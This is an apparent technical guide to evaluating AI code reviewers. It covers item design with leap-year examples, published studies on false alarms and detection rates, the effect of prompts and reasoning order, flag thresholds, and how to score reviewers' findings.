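The statement doesn't help with a specification that asks for "efficient" or "user-friendly" code, because people can reasonably disagree about what those words require. It also excludes things that many teams want from a review, such as readability. Those teams can run a second evaluation with a wider scope, but they will need new labels, since some correct alternates deserve criticism under that standard.

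### Why a fourth item is needed

A reviewer that catches errors in familiar code and passes anything it can't analyze would flag the single-error item and pass both the clean control and the alternate implementation. All three verdicts would be right, but the reviewer would have passed the alternate without having determined whether it works.

An evaluator can expose this habit with a program that is both unusual and wrong. For the leap-year function, changing 16 to 8 in the alternate is enough:

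| | Familiar form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | `y % (16 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0` |
| Wrong for 1800 and 2200 | `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 200 == 0)` | `y % (8 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0` |

A multiple of 25 that is also divisible by 8 is a multiple of 200, so the new program accepts century years divisible by 200, as the single-error item does. The two programs in each row behave identically, and the two in each column differ by one number. If a reviewer flags the familiar faulty program but passes the unusual one, the error can't explain the difference, because both programs fail on the same years.

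Transformation tools make it easy to build such a set. The evaluator applies the same harmless rewrite to the clean control and the single-error item, then checks that each result behaves like the program it came from. If the unusual version uses a different algorithm, the same error may not be possible. The evaluator can then look for an error that has the same witness and affects a similar share of inputs.

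Researchers have built similar items to test whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) has a harmless and a harmful version of each kind of rewrite, and uses tests to confirm which is which. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) combined one harmful change with up to four harmless ones, and also made pairs with only harmless changes. GPT-4.1-nano correctly judged 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones, because it nearly always answered that the programs differed. Every item that is unusual and wrong therefore needs a correct counterpart.

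There is also some evidence that harmless changes can hide errors. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find the line containing a planted fault. Whenever a model succeeded, the researchers made changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, such as adding unused code or misleading comments, and asked it again. The models then failed to find the same fault in 78% of cases.

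That figure probably exaggerates the effect. Haroon and colleagues don't report testing the unchanged programs a second time, and some of the first answers must have been lucky. A model that finds a fault half the time would miss it in half of the second attempts even if the code hadn't changed. To separate the effect of unusual code from chance, an evaluator should run the familiar faulty program as many times as the unusual one.

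## How AI reviewers judge correct but unfamiliar code

In July 2025 Crupi and colleagues ran an experiment close to the full design. They took 332 correct functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both judged correct. They then gave both models a mutant and a harmless rewrite of each function.

A tool made the mutants by editing the text of each function, and the researchers picked one mutant per function at random. They made the rewrites by hand from a list of six edits:

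- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse
- swapping the two branches of an `if`
- swapping two independent statements
- inverting a true-or-false variable
- renaming a variable to `var`
- adding a statement that does nothing

None of these changes the algorithm.

| Reviewer | Language | Flags the mutant | Flags the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 21% |
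| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 97% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python | at least 88% | 54% |

The two models flagged mutants at about the same rate, but GPT-3.5-turbo also flagged more than half of the correct Python rewrites, so it would probably have flagged many of the Python mutants even if the edit had been harmless. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. In Python, it is 61 points for GPT-4-turbo and between 34 and 46 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models responded to the errors, but GPT-3.5-turbo did so much less than one would think from its mutant score.

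The mutants also made detection look easier than it was. When GPT-4-turbo judged model-written functions that had failed their tests, it flagged only 50% in Java and 65% in Python. Part of the gap may arise because the mutants were based on 332 functions that both models had already found easy enough to accept.

Crupi and colleagues don't mention running the tests on the mutants or the rewrites. Some mutants may therefore behave the same as the original code, and if a handmade rewrite contains a mistake, a reviewer that correctly rejects it would appear to have raised a false alarm. Hort and colleagues found that many supposedly harmless rewrites change behaviour, so even edits this simple are worth checking.

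### Whether the rewriting caused the reversals

More importantly, the researchers didn't ask the models to judge the unchanged functions twice, so the 21% and 36% include any cases where GPT-4-turbo would have changed its verdict on identical code. Haroon and colleagues' study of planted faults has the same gap.

The study kept only functions that both models had accepted, so a verdict could change only from acceptance to rejection. In the main part of the study, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the correct Java functions. If its verdicts were random, with a 72% chance of accepting any correct function, it would accept about 72% of the unchanged functions on a second reading, fewer than the 79% it accepted after rewriting. If its verdicts never varied, the rewriting would account for all of the reversals. The truth is somewhere between these two cases, but the published figures don't show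 where. The same doubt applies to Python, where GPT-4-turbo accepted 46% of all the correct functions and 64% of the rewrites.

Other evidence suggests that models change their verdicts fairly often even when the input stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed a GPT model the same pairs of answers twice, with identical instructions, and asked which answer in each pair was better. It made the same choice 85% of the time when the answers were programs, 93% when they were repairs and 70% when they were unit tests. Choosing between two answers is a different task from judging one, so the 15% of choices that changed for programs can't be subtracted from the 21% of Java verdicts that reversed. But if verdicts on unchanged code reversed about that often, the rewriting would explain few of the Java reversals.

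Many wrong rejections also have little to do with how code looks. Crupi and colleagues read 15 wrong rejections by each of eight models. In a third of them, the model had flagged statements that weren't in the function or listed features as missing when they were there. In another 19%, it had misread a statement. A model that makes such mistakes will sometimes reject a rewrite because of an error it could just as easily have made on the original.

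### Comments, names and unused code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judged programs before and after superficial changes. For each of five programming languages, the researchers collected 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one wrong human solution to each. They removed all the comments and asked six models to judge the programs, then added one of six superficial features to every program and asked again. For the commercial models, they averaged the results of three readings.

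The table gives the Python results for two of the models, converted into detection and false alarm rates.

| Feature added | GPT-4o: false alarms | GPT-4o: detection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false alarms | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 63.1% | 35.8% | 80.7% |
| Comment saying the code is correct | 7.8% | 51.0% | 17.2% | 65.3% |
| Comment suggesting an expert wrote it | 15.4% | 60.8% | 36.8% | 81.3% |
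| Comment suggesting a beginner wrote it | 20.4% | 71.0% | 46.8% | 86.8% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 39.5% | 82.5% | 51.3% | 85.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 12.7% | 55.4% | 27.0% | 69.0% |
| A function that the program never uses | 22.3% | 67.2% | 39.3% | 80.2% |

Most of these features made a model stricter or more lenient with correct and faulty code alike. For GPT-4o, the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate was 48 points without any of the features and between 43 and 51 points with one. Its ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones therefore barely changed, even though both rates changed a lot. An evaluator who measured only false alarms would have concluded that a comment saying "correct code" improved both models, and one who measured only detection would have concluded the same about comments describing the wrong task.

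Random names like `zhVMfD` made the models more lenient in about 80% of the comparisons across all the models and languages, even though such names make a program harder for a person to follow. After the renaming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected fewer correct Python programs, but it also missed 31% of the faulty ones, up from 19%. Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names with Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that one-letter names made it slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient. Longer names had a stronger effect.

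Large amounts of unused code had a similar effect. Adding eight unused functions to each Python program lowered Gemini's false alarm rate from 20% to 11% and its detection rate from 64% to 47%. A reviewer can therefore accept an unusual program because it failed to follow the code, which is the reason for including a version that is both unusual and wrong.

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect on GPT-4o. A comment that contradicts the code is a real defect that a human reviewer might mention. But the models had to judge only whether the program solved the stated problem, and the comments didn't affect that.

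The researchers also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. The misleading comments then raised its false alarm rate by 3 points instead of 11. But its false alarm rate on unchanged correct programs rose from 20% to 36%, so it rejected more correct code overall. It couldn't run the test cases and may have got some of the expected results wrong.

### Notes attached to unchanged code

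Reviewers also see information about where code came from. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only a note beside the code. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one wrong in each pair. The note always favoured, or at least described, the first answer. One of the eleven versions called the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft.

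The strongest effects were in a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. One note said that the first answer had a confident, constructive tone and the second a hesitant, somewhat negative one. On the code-writing tasks, this changed the model's accuracy as follows:

| Position of the correct answer | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 93% |
| Second | 44% | 8% |

With the note, the model chose the first answer about 92% of the time, almost regardless of which program worked. It also made the same choice on two readings in 86% of cases, up from 59% without the note. Consistent verdicts therefore don't guarantee that a reviewer is examining the code.

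The GPT model was more accurate, but the notes still affected its judgments. On code-writing tasks, calling the first answer a refined revision raised accuracy from 80% to 89%, while calling it extended and highly detailed lowered accuracy to 70%. When the answers were unit tests, a note that the first one included rich formatting and engaging trivia cut accuracy from 77% to 61%. To save money, the researchers tested this model only with the correct answer in first place. Any increase could therefore mean that the model became more likely to pick the first answer, so it is not evidence that the notes helped it reason.

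This gives an evaluator another reason to doubt a comparison between an ordinary program and an unusual one if the two items also differ in any other way. It doesn't show how a model treats unusual code, because the code was the same throughout.

### Refactored programs

Stronger models have done much better at recognising harmless changes when they could see the original program. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, tested them on refactorings, which restructure a program without changing what it does. Programming tools have automatic commands for many refactorings, and these commands sometimes have bugs.

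One of these bugs was in a tool that moves a piece of code into a new function. The original Java program printed the first element of a list only if a condition was true:

```
if (c) System.out.println(x[0]); else System.out.println("ok");
```

The tool moved this line into a function `g` and replaced it with the call `g(c, x[0])`. Java evaluates `x[0]` before it enters the function, so the new program crashes when the list is empty, even if the condition is false. The tool's developers didn't understand the problem when they first read the bug report.

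The researchers collected 226 faulty refactorings from public bug reports. In 185 cases the new program didn't compile, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. They gave each model both versions and asked whether the second compiled and preserved the behaviour. An answer that the behaviour had changed counted only if the model supplied a test that gave different results on the two versions, which is a stricter rule than most studies use. On the first attempt, GPT-5.4 identified 93.8% of the faulty refactorings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 94.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.6%. The bug reports go back to 2005, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

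To measure false alarms, the researchers added 50 correct refactorings of ten kinds, such as moving a method to another class or renaming a field. GPT-5.4 accepted 48 of them, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, accepted 43. For both refactorings it rejected, GPT-5.4 had written a test that used reflection, a Java feature that lets one program inspect the internals of another. The tests exposed real differences, but the researchers' definition of behaviour excluded them, so GPT-5.4 may not have misread any of the 50 refactorings.

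Two false alarms in 50 is a rate of 4%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. GPT-5.4 also ran with reasoning set to "medium" for the correct refactorings and "none" for the faulty ones, so its 93.8% and 4% don't form a single operating point.

Gheyi and colleagues also repeated the faulty refactorings with a harmless addition to the original program, such as an unused variable, a comment or an extra class. GPT-5.4's detection rate went from 93.8% to 94.2%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 80.5% to 80.1%. Across five runs on the unaltered set, the rates had ranged from 93.8% to 94.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 75.7% to 80.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, so any effect of the additions was indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The experiment with GPT-4-turbo lacked this comparison. Because Gheyi and colleagues tested the additions only on faulty refactorings, their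 results don't show whether the additions would cause false alarms.

These results are good evidence that newer models can follow what small programs do. But the programs in the main set had at most 28 lines before refactoring, and the models always had the original for comparison. A reviewer given only a specification and an unusual program has the harder task of working out how the two are connected.

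### Safe code that looks dangerous

False alarm rates are highest in security. In September 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the Deception Benchmark. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes it as a test of whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. In one example, a web page looks up a user's text in a database, but the program passes the text separately from the query, so an attacker can't use it to insert commands.

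The benchmark has 9,695 scored samples, about half of them vulnerable. In 6,988 of them, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix in the code. In the other 2,707, both versions have the same code but different surroundings. For instance, a network rule outside the program may block the connection an attacker would need. The model classifies one sample at a time as vulnerable or safe.

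Twelve models did this under two prompts, one that asked directly and one that required proof of an exploit.

| Model | Direct: false alarms | Direct: missed | Proof required: false alarms | Proof required: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
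| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, most models behaved much like the imaginary reviewer that flags everything. Mistral Large caught every vulnerability but also flagged 99% of the safe samples. Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best under this prompt, but it still flagged two in five safe samples.

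Requiring proof cut false alarms for every model but also made every model miss more vulnerabilities. This was more than a shift towards leniency, since the difference between GPT-5.4's detection rate and its false alarm rate rose from 17.5 percentage points to 56.3. Some of that rise was expected, because a reviewer that flags nearly everything can't show a large difference however much it understands. Still, the results with the second prompt showed that GPT-5.4 could separate the two kinds of sample better than its results with the first had suggested. No model got both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for practical use.

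These rates don't describe ordinary code, because AWS chose the samples to be difficult. It tested candidate samples on leading models, discarded those that a model got right easily, and made others harder. The models still caught nearly all the vulnerable samples, so the selection evidently made the test harder mainly by keeping safe samples that models tended to flag. The selection also makes the models harder to compare, since Claude Opus 5 may have done better because it reasons better, or because AWS used other models to choose the samples.

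GPT-5.4's false alarm rate depends heavily on the items it reviews. It rejected 4% of the correct refactorings, 29% of Mahmud's correct hardware modules and, with the direct prompt, 81% of the safe samples here. The tasks and prompts also differed, and none of these figures alone represents the model's overall false alarm rate.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result. Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's answers or the original reasoning. If they couldn't resolve a disagreement, AWS moved the sample to an unscored pool instead of changing its label. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far too low to account for false alarm rates of 40% or more.

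The benchmark has no safe code that is free of alarming patterns. AWS concludes that the models stop reasoning once they see a vulnerability pattern. That is plausible, and the large improvement from demanding proof supports it. But asking directly whether code is vulnerable might also make a model flag ordinary programs. If Mistral Large flagged 95% of those too, the dangerous appearance of the benchmark's samples would explain very little. Testing ordinary safe code with the same prompt would show how much of each false alarm rate comes from the code's appearance.

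### Whether a different algorithm causes false alarms

None of these experiments includes a correct program that uses a different algorithm, the kind of alternate implementation that differs most from what a reviewer expects. Crupi and colleagues changed the surface of the code, as did Moon and colleagues. Refactoring goes further and can move code between functions and classes, but it normally keeps the algorithm. The Deception Benchmark varies whether dangerous-looking code has effective protection.

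The closest thing to evidence is a comparison of human-written and model-written code. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the 184 human-written Java solutions, although all of them passed their tests. It rejected 28% of all the correct Java functions, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct model-written ones. The researchers suggest that human code is less natural to a language model.

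That may be true, but the two groups also solve different problems. The human solutions cover every problem in the set, including any that no model could solve. The models' correct solutions cover only problems that at least one model could solve, which are probably also easier to judge. Comparing human and model solutions to the same problems would remove this difference, but it wouldn't separate the effect of an unusual algorithm from that of unusual names or layout.

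The evidence that AI reviewers react to form is strong for comments and variable names, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025, because Moon and colleagues compared each altered program with the original. It is weaker for rewritten loops and reordered statements, where chance could explain many of the reversals. Newer models seem to have trouble with code that looks dangerous but little trouble with small refactorings. None of the five studies tested the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models, so even the newer results may be out of date.

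An evaluator could use Jangra and Muresan's pairs of contest solutions to test directly whether an unusual algorithm affects a reviewer's verdict. The evaluator would check that both solutions in a pair are correct and find out which uses the rarer method, then give both the same formatting and neutral variable names and have the reviewer judge each several times. If the reviewer rejected the rarer solutions more often across many problems, and the two groups were about equally long and complicated, the unfamiliar method would be the most likely reason.

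## Presenting the items and scoring the reviews

Changing the wording of the task or the rule for what counts as a flag can move a reviewer's rates by tens of percentage points, even when the code stays the same. A published rate therefore means little without that wording and rule, and two reviewers' results are comparable only if the evaluator used the same ones for both.

### Showing one version at a time

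The reviewer should see one version of a program per session, with no memory of the others. Mahmud had models judge the two hardware modules of a pair separately, then also showed them both modules together and asked which one met the specification. GPT-4.1 judged both modules correctly in 40% of pairs when it saw them separately. When it saw them together, it chose the right one in 62% of pairs regardless of which came first. Seeing both versions is an unfair advantage, since nobody reviewing real code has a correct version to compare it with. It also introduces a bias from the order of the modules. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of the 114 pairs when the modules swapped places, and in 16 of those it chose whichever came first.

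If a reviewer only reads what it receives, the evaluator can keep items separate by starting a new session for each one. An agent may also keep notes or leave files behind, so the evaluator has to reset the agent's whole workspace between items.

The order of the items should be random even if the reviewer retains no memory of earlier items. Companies sometimes update the models they host, and if all the faulty items came first, an update halfway through a run would look like a difference in how the reviewer handles faulty and correct code.

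The instructions should be the same for every item and shouldn't suggest whether it contains an error. "Find the bug" implies that there is one. Mahmud's instructions warned models not to assume that code is correct just because its syntax is valid, but didn't warn them against inventing requirements. This omission may have contributed to the high false alarm rates. Item numbers should be random, because a label can reveal the answer, just as a file name can.

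The evaluator should save the exact text that the reviewer received and read some of it. In one of Dong's studies, the reviewer read the wrong program 384 times because the software looked up programs by problem instead of by individual solution. The automatic checks all passed because they only confirmed that each condition of the experiment showed the same program. The AI agent running the study noticed the mistake when it saw that a program on its scoring sheet returned the value that the hidden tests supposedly rejected.

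Failed runs need their own category. If a reviewer crashes and returns nothing, a carelessly written script will record a pass, which is the correct answer on a clean control. Formatting can cause similar problems. In Mahmud's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied in exactly the requested format only a third of the time, and most of the other replies began with some prose. Mahmud could still extract every verdict, but a stricter script would have discarded most of them.

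### Setting the threshold for a flag

Many review tools return a list of comments with no overall verdict, so the evaluator has to decide which comments count as a flag. That decision can reverse a ranking of the tools.

Dong's system labels each finding as blocking or advisory. GPT-5.6 Terra (the system's usual reviewer) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read 110 faulty and 150 correct Python functions eight times. Dong then counted each model's stored findings in two ways.

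| What counts as a flag | GPT-5.6 Terra: detection | GPT-5.6 Terra: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: detection | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocking finding | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Claude looks almost useless under the first rule, but under the second it flags far more of the faulty programs than GPT does, and also more of the correct ones. Claude evidently reported many problems without rating them serious enough to block the code. The comparison isn't quite even, because one of Claude's settings made its eight readings nearly identical, so rereading gave it few new chances to flag anything.

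One sentence in the instructions can also shift the threshold. When Dong told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs in a single reading, up from 10. It also flagged seven more of 56 correct programs, although an increase that small could be due to chance.

The simplest solution is to ask for a yes-or-no verdict and state the condition for a yes, such as at least one problem that breaks the specification. Before running a tool that can't give a verdict, the evaluator should choose the severity level that counts as a flag.

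### Asking for reasons before or after the verdict

Jin and Chen found that asking reviewers to explain their verdicts often made them reject more correct code. They took more than 700 programming problems from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of short algorithms with known bugs) and showed five models a correct and a faulty solution to each. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second asked for a verdict and then a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives the false alarm rates on HumanEval.

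| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, then explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o changed the most. Between the first prompt and the third, it went from missing four faulty programs to missing none, but its wrong rejections rose from 43 to 120.

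Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and Mistral raised fewer false alarms on all three problem sets. Asking for both an explanation and a fix gave a higher false alarm rate than asking only for a verdict in all fifteen combinations of model and problem set. That consistency is more convincing than the size of any one change, because the rates varied between experiments. When Jin and Chen used the third prompt again in a later experiment, Claude's rate on HumanEval rose from 36% to 46%, and Gemini's fell from 34% to 25%.

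Mahmud seems to have found the opposite, since asking for reasoning sharply reduced false alarms. The standard instructions asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. Mahmud reversed that order and, as a separate change, asked the model to trace step by step what the circuit does. The three models in the table had gained the most from both changes together, so they probably show the effect at its largest.

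| Instructions | GPT-4.1: false alarms | GPT-4.1: missed | GPT-4.1 mini: false alarms | GPT-4.1 mini: missed | Gemma 4 31B: false alarms | Gemma 4 31B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% | 1.8% | 53.5% | 2.6% | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61.4% | 3.5% | 58.8% | 3.5% | 34.2% | 1.8% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% | 10.5% | 23.7% | 13.2% | 27.2% | 2.6% |
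| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19.3% | 8.8% | 18.4% | 14.0% | 15.8% | 3.5% |

All three models raised less than half as many false alarms when they traced the circuit before giving a verdict. Tracing it afterwards made little difference. Both GPT models also missed more bugs when they traced first, but the drop in false alarms was worth it. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, wrongly rejected 40 fewer of the 114 correct modules and missed 13 more of the 114 faulty ones.

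The two studies are consistent because a language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change it. All of Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so they correspond to the top two rows of the table above. Their results show that asking for explanations and fixes can make a reviewer stricter, but the study didn't test reasoning before a decision.

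Requesting an explanation can affect the verdict even when the explanation itself can't, because the model reads all its instructions before it starts to answer. The third prompt required further work only if the model rejected the code, which may have suggested that a fault was likely. This can't be the whole reason, since the second prompt required an explanation whatever the verdict and GPT-4o still rejected twice as much correct code.

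In 15 of the responses in Mahmud's study, the model gave a verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma accepted a module that was supposed to compute the logical operation XNOR, then explained that it was buggy because it computed XOR, the reverse. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, they got all 15 right.

Models that already reason at length have less to gain. For example, the order hardly affected the Claude models or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Not every kind of preparation helps. When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before its verdict, it rejected more correct programs than before. Repeating the question was also no substitute for better instructions. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the models gave the same verdict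 all five times on more than 90% of items.

For a comparison between models, putting the reasoning first is the fairer choice, because it gives those that would otherwise answer at once a chance to think. Instructions along these lines would work for the leap-year items:

```
Decide whether the code meets its specification. It may or may not
contain an error.

1. Work through what the code does.
2. List any problems, or write "none". For each problem, give the location,
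   what goes wrong, an input that shows it, and the output that the
   specification requires for that input.
3. Give a verdict: FLAG if at least one problem breaks the specification,
   otherwise PASS.
```

When testing a finished product, however, the evaluator should leave its instructions alone, because its makers have usually chosen them carefully and customers will use the product with them. The evaluator should also report that the products ran under different instructions.

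### Telling the reviewer what it is reviewing

Dong's experiment with scientific code shows how much the task description can matter. GPT-5.6 Terra read 81 faulty and 150 correct programs from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps and has tests written by scientists for each step. Each program carried out one step.

In the first version of the experiment, the task began with a description of the whole research problem. In the second version, Dong named the step's function as the thing to deliver, moved the description to the end and marked it as background. The reviewer also no longer had to judge functions from earlier steps. The programs were byte-for-byte identical in both versions.

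| Task description | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 19.0 points |
| One step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 36.8 points |
| One step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 41.9 points |

The clearer task nearly doubled the difference between the two rates. The number of readings is also part of the threshold. In the third row, counting a program as flagged if the reviewer objected to it in any of eight readings added more false alarms than detections.

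Dong ran the second version after the first, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed to the 33-point fall in false alarms, but only a large change could explain all of it. The remaining 36% may not all be mistakes, because some of SciCode's specifications contradict their tests.

Detection fell from 87.7% to 72.8%, but the real loss may be smaller. A reviewer that objects to a step because it doesn't solve the whole problem will make the same objection when the step also contains an error, and the first version would have counted that as a detection. Dong didn't establish which flags pointed at the errors, so nobody knows how many of the 12 lost detections had identified one.

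### When a flag is a detection

A flag on a single-error item counts as a detection only if one of the reviewer's findings names the planted error. Mahmud checked this for all 1,309 cases in which a reviewer had correctly called a faulty module buggy. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each explanation alongside the specification, both versions of the module and the output of the failed simulation, without being told which reviewer had written it. They classified the explanation as naming the real defect, claiming a defect that didn't exist or being too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements.

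About 94% of the explanations named the real defect, including every one from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 (without extended thinking). Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but named the defect in only 41% of them, so counting flags alone would nearly double its detection rate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset signal worked incorrectly, but they reported a legal piece of syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset.

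GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules, but only eight or nine of its 112 flags on faulty modules rested on false claims. So a reviewer that often invents objections to correct code can still identify the real problems in faulty code.

The audit has weaknesses. The two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but they would have agreed on about 84% by chance because each gave nearly all of them the same label. Each also rated explanations from its own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 points in Claude's case. A person checked the 50 explanations the judges had labelled as false claims and confirmed 48, but nobody systematically checked the ones labelled as correct. The 94% could therefore be somewhat too high.

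To score findings consistently, the evaluator needs a written rule for what counts as naming the error. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) has a good rule for matching bug reports. Two reports describe the same bug if fixing the cause of either would also fix the other. An evaluator might apply this rule as follows to the leap-year program with 200 in place of 400, assuming that the specification promises a whole number as input.

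| Finding | Score |
|---|---|
| "The last divisor should be 400." | Names the planted error |
| "It accepts 1800, which is not a leap year." | Names the planted error |
| "The century logic looks suspicious." | Too vague |
| "It rejects 2000, which is a leap year." | False claim |
| "It crashes if the year is a piece of text." | True, but outside the specification |
| "A library function would be easier to read." | Style remark |

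If a reviewer flags the program and gives only the fourth finding, the evaluator should record a missed error and a false claim. The evaluator should decide in advance how to score findings that are partly right. For example, a reviewer might correctly say that the last divisor should be 400 but wrongly give 1900 as a year the program mishandles. Fixing the cause it names would remove the planted error, so it is reasonable to count this as a detection and note the bad example separately.

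Matching on the type of error is less reliable. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether models' explanations for correctly rejecting code matched the recorded symptom and type of bug. For GPT-4o's own explanations, the symptom matched 94.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the set of problems, but the type matched only 58.3% to 70.8% of the time. The symptom was often just "incorrect output", which fits almost any bug. Matching on type, however, can be too strict. In one example, a function for counting digits stopped its loop when the number reached 12. The model's explanation quoted that condition and suggested continuing the loop to 0, which would have fixed the bug. It didn't count as a match because it described the bug as missing logic, while the answer key listed it as a wrong value.

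The evaluator should report the detection rate twice, once counting every flag and once counting only flags that name the planted error. The two rates are often close. In Dong's study of scientific data, the reviewer flagged 65 faulty tables and named the planted fault in 61. For the other four, it asked for fuller column descriptions, as it also did for some clean tables. A wide gap like Llama's suggests that many of the flags were correct only by luck.

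### Findings about something else

A reviewer that names the planted error may also make five other comments, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Counting them all as false positives would penalize reviewers for finding real but unlisted bugs, like those that turned up in Anthropic's benchmark.

Paina and colleagues show how large that mistake can be. They took 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the developers fixed over the next 18 months. Then they had AI agents search the original versions for bugs. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched the list, so by that measure more than nine in ten were wrong.

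The researchers then gave samples of the findings to a panel of four models that had also powered some of the agents. These judges had access to the code and were told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. They confirmed 84% of the findings that weren't on the list, so most of those findings were real bugs that the developers hadn't fixed. The researchers estimated that even a perfect searcher that reported only bugs the developers would fix within five to ten years would have matched the list just 26% to 47% of the time.

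The 84% leaves out findings the panel couldn't decide. A researcher also graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's answers. Both could decide only 131 of these, and they agreed on 93% of those. The true share of real bugs may therefore be lower than 84%. The measured share also varied by model, from about 64% to 95%, which would hardly have shown up from matching findings against the developers' list.

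Pereira and colleagues deal with extra comments differently. Each pull request in their benchmark has one known defect, and a language model classifies every review comment as identifying that defect, making another valid suggestion, or noise. They report the share of known defects found and, separately, a usefulness rate, which is the share of comments in the first two categories.

It is sensible to keep the share of defects found separate from the share of comments judged useful. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, but the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. The usefulness rate is hard to trust because it depends heavily on the judge. Three judges scored the same comments, which GPT-5-mini had written in a single pass over 174 pull requests.

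| Judge | Known defects found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.0% | 36.6% |

The judges roughly agreed on how many known defects the reviewer had found, which they could decide by comparing its comments with a description of the bug. They needed the code to tell whether any other comment was valid, but Pereira and colleagues gave them only the bug's description and the names of the files changed in the fix. The judges were also instructed to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful and to call the rest valid, so a confident false claim could easily be counted as valid.

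People find this sorting difficult too. Three experienced developers labelled 60 of the comments, and pairs of them agreed 48% to 75% of the time.

GitHub's *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) takes another approach to the incomplete list. It is a benchmark of representative pull requests whose correct answers come from several sources. Using several sources should miss fewer bugs than using one, since a bug that no developer reported may still appear in another source. But the combined list can't be complete either, so a finding that isn't on it still needs checking.

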